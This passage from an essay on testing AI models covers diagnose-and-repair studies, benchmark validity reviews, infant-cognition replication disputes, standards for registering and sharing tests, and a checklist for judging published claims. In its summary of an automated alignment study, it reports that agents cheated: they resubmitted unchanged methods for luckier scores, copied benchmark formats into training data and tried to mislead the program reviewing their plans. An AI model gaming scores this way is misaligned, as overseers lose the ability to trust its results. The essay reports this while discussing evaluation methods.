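| Diagnosis | Supported | Supported | Not confirmed |

These figures imply between 125 and 128 unseen cases per task. The paired 95% intervals for the improvement run from about 21 to 40 points for ChartQA, 6 to 21 for word sorting and 8 to 26 for MMAU, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the three improvements.

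The broken cases are few, but they matter because they are a notable share of the answers the model originally got right. Nemotron sorted 15 of 125 lists correctly before the repair, and it got 5 of those 15, or a third, wrong afterward. The corresponding losses were about 10% on ChartQA and 15% on MMAU. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, especially in word sorting, where one of the supported hypotheses was that the model's output was unstable. Running the unchanged model twice would show how many answers switch between right and wrong without any repair.

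### A working repair with no confirmed cause

On MMAU, the agent's tests did not confirm any of its hypotheses about why the model failed. The results for two were inconclusive, and the agent refuted a third, that the model was relying on its expectations about language. The agent still used the two inconclusive hypotheses to look for a repair, and found one that raised accuracy by 17 points.

The hypothesis remains inconclusive despite that success, because verifying an answer could help a model that mishears a sound, misreads the options or makes careless slips. It also gives the model more computation, which might help whatever the cause of the errors. Liu, Jin and colleagues therefore call this an empirical repair and leave its mechanism open. Their acceptance rule requires a supported diagnosis, so under a strict reading EvalRx would have to reject the repair. A company that only wants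 better answers might reasonably use it anyway, but shouldn't rely on the proposed cause to predict where the model will fail next.

A sham repair can help separate these explanations. The tester builds a scaffold with the same number of calls and about the same number of tokens, but leaves out the step meant to address the cause. For MMAU, the model could describe the recording a second time instead of verifying its answer. If accuracy rises just as much, the verification did not cause the improvement.

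Even the ChartQA diagnosis only loosely matches its repair. The supported hypotheses concerned calculation errors and consistency across datasets, but transcribing a chart and zooming in should mainly help the model read it. Misread numbers may have caused the wrong calculations. A tester could check this by giving the model the correct numbers as text. If most of the errors disappeared, the problem was in reading the chart; otherwise, it was in the calculation.

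### How much did the diagnoses contribute?

EvalRx lets testers set aside fresh cases for the verification stage, but Liu, Jin and colleagues didn't do so in these experiments, so the agent tested its hypotheses on the same cases it had used to form them. Fixing the wording of a hypothesis beforehand stops the agent from changing its prediction after a disappointing result, but the agent is still testing it on cases it has already seen. Making a controlled change to the input partly addresses the reuse of cases, because it produces new answers that can contradict the hypothesis.

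The researchers explain that each failure mode had few examples, and that in pilot runs, testing on separate cases left the agent with few supported hypotheses to guide its repairs. This is a real difficulty, but it also means some of the diagnoses might have failed a test on new cases.

The improvements are better established than the explanations, because the final comparison tested the repairs on cases that the agent hadn't seen. Across language, images and audio, average accuracy rose for all 12 combinations of model family and type of input, by 1.4 to 10.9 percentage points and by 5.8 on average. But these results partly reflect the procedure. When EvalRx rejects a repair, it keeps the old model, so a harmful repair counts as no change. It also uses the same cases to decide whether to accept a repair and to measure its reported gain, which biases the average upwards somewhat.

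A more important gap is that the researchers didn't compare EvalRx with a direct search for repairs using the same resources, which they leave to future work. An agent told only to raise the score, with the same number of attempts, might have found the same prompts and scaffolds. The choice of agent also seems to affect which model improves most. On the language tasks, the largest gain was 16.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite when Claude ran the investigation, and 16.2 points for Gemma-4-E2B when Gemini ran it, both in word sorting.

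### Training on diagnosed weaknesses

There is some evidence that a diagnosis improves a repair when the amount of training data is equal. Zeng and colleagues built EvalTree to list a model's weak skills, then used the lists to choose training data. They had a language model write new problems and answers, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them. In one condition, the instructions for writing problems described only the general ability that the MATH benchmark measures. In the others, each problem targeted a randomly chosen weakness from a list made by EvalTree or one of its rivals, TextDiff and QualEval. They used the same amount of data in every condition and repeated the training with five random seeds.

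EvalTree's list led to a gain on MATH 2.5 times as large as the general description did. It also beat the rival lists, both on MATH and on a data-science programming benchmark with a different model. Specific instructions may produce more varied problems than a general one, whether or not they name real weaknesses, and this could explain the list's lead over the general description. It can't easily explain the lead over the two rival lists, which also gave specific instructions. A list of specific skills the model was already good at would have been a further control.

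The experiment shows that knowing where a model fails helps in choosing what to teach it, but not why the model was weak at those skills. The researchers measured the result only on unseen problems from the same benchmarks, so the training could have harmed other abilities without their noticing.

### Repairs found by direct search

Direct search can also work well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of undesirable behaviour, including deception, invented claims and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The agents worked on small open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights.

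For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to plan their next attempt. They could not copy answers from a stronger model. For each benchmark, the program calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

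(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

It combined these shares by taking their geometric mean, which favors even progress. With two benchmarks, closing 80% of one gap and 20% of the other gives √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, while closing one gap completely and leaving the other untouched gives zero. The program also rejected any method for which the whole 95% interval for the new score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions lay below the old score, so small losses could get through.

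For all ten behaviours, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large and, in a further check, reduced the behaviour in nearly all of the simulated conversations. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above average by luck alone. The results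 on the unseen benchmark are more reliable evidence because the agents didn't use it to choose their methods.

Some agents tried to benefit from this kind of luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. Others imitated the format of the benchmarks in their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the reported methods came from these attempts.

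These agents didn't have to establish why a model was deceptive or sycophantic before repairing it. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the target model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier research. The study therefore weakens the argument that a repair needs a confirmed diagnosis. It also shows that direct search depends on good benchmarks for a failure that people have already identified.

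Many important failures have no such benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many alignment research tasks have results that are hard to judge, so automated research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. In those cases a confirmed explanation might be more valuable, because it can predict failures that nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

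### Telling a general repair from a patch

Testing a repair on unseen cases guards against a fix that fits only the old ones. But if the new cases come from the same benchmark, they share its wording, answer format and any artefacts. The models that learned rules about "more than" also succeeded on unseen cases. A general repair should still work on cases from another source, as Chen and colleagues' methods did, and should not change answers that need no correction.

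Suppose a developer fine-tunes the date model on questions about intervals that include 29 February in 2020, 2024 or 2028. The errors disappear on new questions of the same kind. The model might have learned the calendar, or it might have learned to add a day to every question about those three years. It might also have learned that every fourth year is a leap year, which is wrong for 2100. If the original model treated all years as ordinary, the three possibilities lead to different answers:

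| New question | Learned the calendar | Adds a day for the three years | Treats every fourth year as a leap year |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to March 2028 | Right | Right | Right |
| April to May 2028 | Right | One day too long | Right |
| February to March 2032 | Right | One day too short | Right |
| February to March 2100 | Right | Right | One day too long |

The first row resembles the training questions, so it can't separate the three. The second row contains a trained year but no leap day, so it exposes a correction that the model applies too widely. The third row exposes one that it applies too narrowly.

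The tester can also ask the repaired model how many days 2028 has. If it used to answer 365 and now answers 366, even though the training questions didn't cover the length of a year, that is better evidence for the diagnosis than more correct answers about intervals. If it still answers 365, it has learned to get the intervals right in some other way, and related errors may remain.

The tester also needs enough cases that the model got right before the repair. A repair that breaks none of 15 such cases could still break almost a fifth of all such cases.

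## Standards for a research programme built on such tests

A careful study of one failure can take months, and the developer may replace the model before the study comes out. Other people can build on such a study only if they can check it, repeat it on newer models and combine its results with those of other studies. Most published benchmarks make this difficult.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

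*Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, reviews 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The selection began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out irrelevant papers, leaving 522. From these, 29 experts selected the final 445. For each paper, an expert recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its creators made.

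Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the capability or other property they were measuring. The experts judged 47.8% of those definitions (about 37% of all the papers) to be contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical case, because people disagree about what it covers. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, but merely suggesting that the design captured users' intentions better counted as evidence. Fewer than a third compared their results with a more realistic setting.

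These percentages are approximate. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, so it provides little evidence about the tests developers build for themselves.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

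1. Define what the benchmark measures, including what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure only that, and test separately for other skills the tasks require, such as following a strict format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks. Exams that forbid calculators, for instance, use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so they don't predict how a model will do with harder numbers.
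4. State the limitations of any reused dataset.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some items private.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, and check whether they come from the capability in question or from something else.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Its creators defined the task clearly and wrote new problems for it, but they kept none of them private and did not analyse errors. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic.

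### Mitchell's six principles

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who worked on the letter-string and ConceptARC studies, thinks AI researchers should borrow methods from the study of babies and animals. Mitchell published *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* in *AI Magazine* in 2026. Mitchell's blog post *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* sets out six principles:

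1. Watch for the human tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey that appears to be smiling is actually terrified.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and design controls for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
3. Vary the items to test whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Distinguish competence from performance. Jean Piaget concluded that babies under about nine months don't know that hidden objects still exist, because they don't search for them. Later researchers argued that the babies may know this but forget to search or be unable to coordinate the movements.
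6. Analyse errors, and welcome negative results.

A single team can follow most of these principles, but the second is hard to follow alone because people are rarely good at finding flaws in their own favourite explanation. Mitchell uses the dispute over whether babies prefer helpful characters to show how other teams can help.

### How repeated challenges changed a claim about babies

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom found in 2007 that babies aged 6 and 10 months preferred a puppet that helped a climber up a hill to one that pushed it down. The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that babies simply like upward movement. The preference disappeared when they replaced the climber with a block that had no eyes and never moved by itself.

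After watching the first team's published videos, Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012) proposed in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* that babies were responding to the climber's bounce at the top of the hill. The two explanations predict different choices if the climber instead bounces at the bottom, after the hinderer has pushed it down. In that condition, most babies chose the hinderer.

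Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the new scenes differed in more than the bouncing. The original climber's eyes always pointed uphill, but in the new version the pupils were loose and gravity pulled them downhill, so babies may not have understood that the climber wanted to reach the top. Hamlin showed babies videos from both teams in which the climber bounced at the top. If bouncing explained the preference, babies should have preferred the helper in both, but they did so only with the original videos. A second experiment varied the climber's gaze and the bouncing separately, and Hamlin concluded that it also supported the social explanation.

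Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) attempted another replication in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, with detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure. The babies they tested were somewhat older and showed no preference.

| Study | Scene | Babies who chose the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Scarf and colleagues | Bounce at the top | 12 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | Bounce at the bottom | 4 of 16 |
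| Scarf and colleagues | Bounce at both | 8 of 16 |
| Hamlin | Original team's videos | 20 of 24 |
| Hamlin | Scarf team's videos | 9 of 24 |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | New animated videos | 16 of 32 |

All these samples are small. For 12 babies out of 16, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 51% to 90%. A much larger study, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024), used the same method in 37 laboratories and found no significant preference for the helper.

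Even that didn't settle the question. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), including Hamlin, look back on ten years of large replications and find it hard to tell whether the 2024 result reflects the babies, the chosen method or something else, such as the pandemic. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct a poor measure. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a preference for helpers in a preregistered experiment that used a different scene and recorded where babies looked instead of what they reached for.

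The claim is weaker than it was in 2007, but researchers now know that a new test has to control for the bouncing and for the climber's gaze and movement. They learned this because both teams published their videos, which let each find details the other had overlooked. Research on AI has had a few similar exchanges, such as those over letter strings and Tower of Hanoi. Mitchell thinks there are too few, partly because reviewers at AI conferences often dismiss follow-up work as "incremental".

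### What each study should provide

Testers should register each prediction before running the test by posting the written hypothesis on a public site that records the date. They should also register how they will score runs that involve cheating. If the hypothesis is that a model can't do something, they should list the elicitation methods they will try and specify when they will stop.

Registration is easier to abuse in AI than in research on babies, because a tester can try the items on a model in a few minutes and then register the result as a prediction. Registering before the model's release prevents this. If the model is already available, a second person can write the final items after the registration. Exploratory work doesn't need registration if the paper labels it exploratory.

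**Shared items and transcripts.** Outsiders need to see a test to find its flaws, but items on the public web may end up in training data. One compromise is to publish a sample of the items, keep the rest private and let independent reviewers inspect everything. Transcripts need the same treatment, because they usually contain the task and often its answer. Bean and colleagues also recommend adding a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps developers filter the test out of their training data.

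A tester can safely publish a full table of which model passed which numbered item, because it reveals none of the questions. Other researchers can use it to recalculate confidence intervals or compare two models item by item. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* released outputs as well as item-level scores for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Testing a commercial model usually means sending private questions to its developer's servers, so the tester needs either an agreement that the developer won't keep them or a supply of new questions to replace them.

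**Exact model versions.** The psychologist Michael Frank argued in a Twitter thread that results from chat models cannot be reproduced without version numbers and random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random choices. Frank (2023) suggested treating such models as "non-human subjects". A paper should therefore report the test conditions, the dated version of the model instead of a product name, and the company whose servers ran it.

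**Negative results.** False alarms can build up across teams as well as within one study. If 20 teams test an effect that doesn't exist, and only the one that finds it by chance publishes, readers will see one positive study and no negative ones. Some journals prevent this with registered reports, in which they review the design and agree to publish before anyone knows the outcome.

**Critics should help design the test.** If Scarf's team had shown Hamlin its scenes before testing any babies, the team could have corrected the climber's eyes. A critic who checked the River Crossing puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* might have noticed that some were impossible. The critic and the testers should also agree beforehand on what result would change each side's mind. If the critic still raises a new objection afterwards, readers can then see that it is new.

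**A date for retesting.** A result for one version of a model remains true of that version, but people tend to quote it as a fact about AI in general. Each paper should give a date after which nobody should cite its claim as current without a new test. A new model, a much better scaffold or a leak of the test items should bring that date forward. Claims that models can't do something should have the earliest retest dates. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, so a one-year limit would have been too long for a claim about what models could not do on that test.

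### Models that change or disappear

Careful studies can stay useful even though models change faster than the studies can finish. Seventeen years passed between the first study of helpers and the 37-laboratory replication, and no AI model stays in use that long. But a hypothesis about a way of training models can outlast any one model. Much of the work also goes into designing the test, and other researchers can reuse a design. McCoy and colleagues, for example, could reuse their cipher test when o1 came out.

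A company that must decide this week whether to release a product has to rely on a quicker test, and should make a narrower claim.

Companies also withdraw or alter their models, which makes exact replication impossible. But if a claim is about a type of model, researchers can still test it on the original model's successors, just as other teams could repeat the 2007 study with new babies because its claim was about babies in general.

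It also helps to run every test on an open model, because anyone can keep a copy of its weights. If a later team reproduces the earlier result on the open model but not on the commercial one, the team's set-up probably didn't cause the difference. But the open model may be too weak to show the behaviour being tested, so this only checks the method and can't replace the original commercial model.

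### Are rankings enough?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but argues that benchmarks have still worked, because they rank models reliably even when the scores mean little. His main evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet by a wide margin. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes this result as the start of the "deep learning revolution".

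In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt describes ImageNot, a dataset built to be the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. Researchers trained the important models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. In general, accuracy changes from one dataset to another even when the datasets are similar, but the ranking of models mostly stays the same. Hardt therefore considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks.

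If that is right, a developer choosing between two models doesn't need a valid measure of "reasoning", as long as the better model consistently scores higher. But Hardt thinks the argument is less secure for language models. ImageNet models all learned from the same data, whereas each language model learns from different data, and some have had more practice at the kind of task in the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from contamination, because the developer has not trained on the test items and has done nothing wrong. The extra practice still distorts comparisons, because it can let a weaker model score higher.

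One proposed remedy is to give every model the same preparation by fine-tuning it on the same task before the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026) reports that benchmarks often rank models in contradictory ways even when they are meant to capture similar skills, and that the rankings agree much better after this preparation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gets a similar result on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, with a method that needs no separate training data.

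This makes rankings more trustworthy, but they then show which model is best after training, which is what a developer who plans to fine-tune a model wants to know. Most users take the model as it is, so the original ranking may be more relevant to them, even if it partly reflects practice. Hardt compares multi-task benchmarks to elections in which each task votes on the order of the models, and adding some weak models can change which of the top models comes first.

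A consistent ranking also doesn't show which capability produced it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that rankings on benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as rankings on benchmarks for the same capability. One measure of social bias, BBQ-accuracy, matched the reasoning benchmarks more closely than it matched other bias benchmarks. Companies often report no other bias result with a new model, so an apparent improvement in bias could mean only that the model reasons better.

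Hardt's argument is therefore a good defence of using benchmarks to choose between models. It doesn't help someone who needs to know whether any model is good enough for a job, or where the best one will fail.

### Quick tests for developers

Developers make many decisions a day and can't register a prediction for each. Hardt's history shows how useful a crude test can be. CIFAR-10 contains only tiny images in ten classes, yet researchers used it for years to pick promising designs before training larger versions on ImageNet. They later confirmed that the two benchmarks ranked popular models in largely the same order.

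A developer can treat such a test as exploratory and occasionally check that it still agrees with a slower, more careful one. The check matters because a team that uses the same small test for every decision will gradually fit its model to that test. The stricter standards apply once the developer publishes a claim that other people will rely on.

### A checklist for judging a published claim

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biochemist Steph Batalis suggests starting by asking what a test measured and what claims that supports, as scientists do with any experiment. Batalis gives the example of a model that can find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. This is not direct evidence that the model can help a person work out why a real experiment failed.

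The questions below break those two into smaller ones. Counting the "yes" answers would be misleading, because a single serious fault, such as a broken scoring program, can invalidate an otherwise careful study.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the claim specify the model version, settings, tools and scaffold? | Nobody can repeat the test or tell which system it describes. |
| Does it define the capability, and do the items cover that definition? | The result applies only to tasks like those in the test. |
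| Did the testers state beforehand what result would refute the claim? | Treat the finding as exploratory. |
| Would a model using memory or a shortcut have scored differently? | The model succeeded, but perhaps without the capability. |
| Did people check the tasks and the scoring program? | Both passes and failures may be errors in the test. |
| Did the testers look for contamination and cheating, and say how they handled them? | The score may be too high. |
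| If the claim is that a model can't do something, did they try several ways of eliciting it? | The model failed only under those conditions. |
| Is there a confidence interval that allows for related items and repeated runs? | Ignore small differences between models. |
| Did any reported failure pattern hold up on new cases? | The pattern may be a coincidence. |
| Did the testers change the supposed cause and see the predicted effect? | The explanation is still a guess. |
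| Can outsiders see item-level results and at least some items and transcripts? | Readers have to take the analysis on trust. |
| Has anyone who doubted the claim tried to refute it? | An obvious rival explanation may remain. |
| Is the result recent enough for the models now in use? | Treat it as history until someone repeats the test. |
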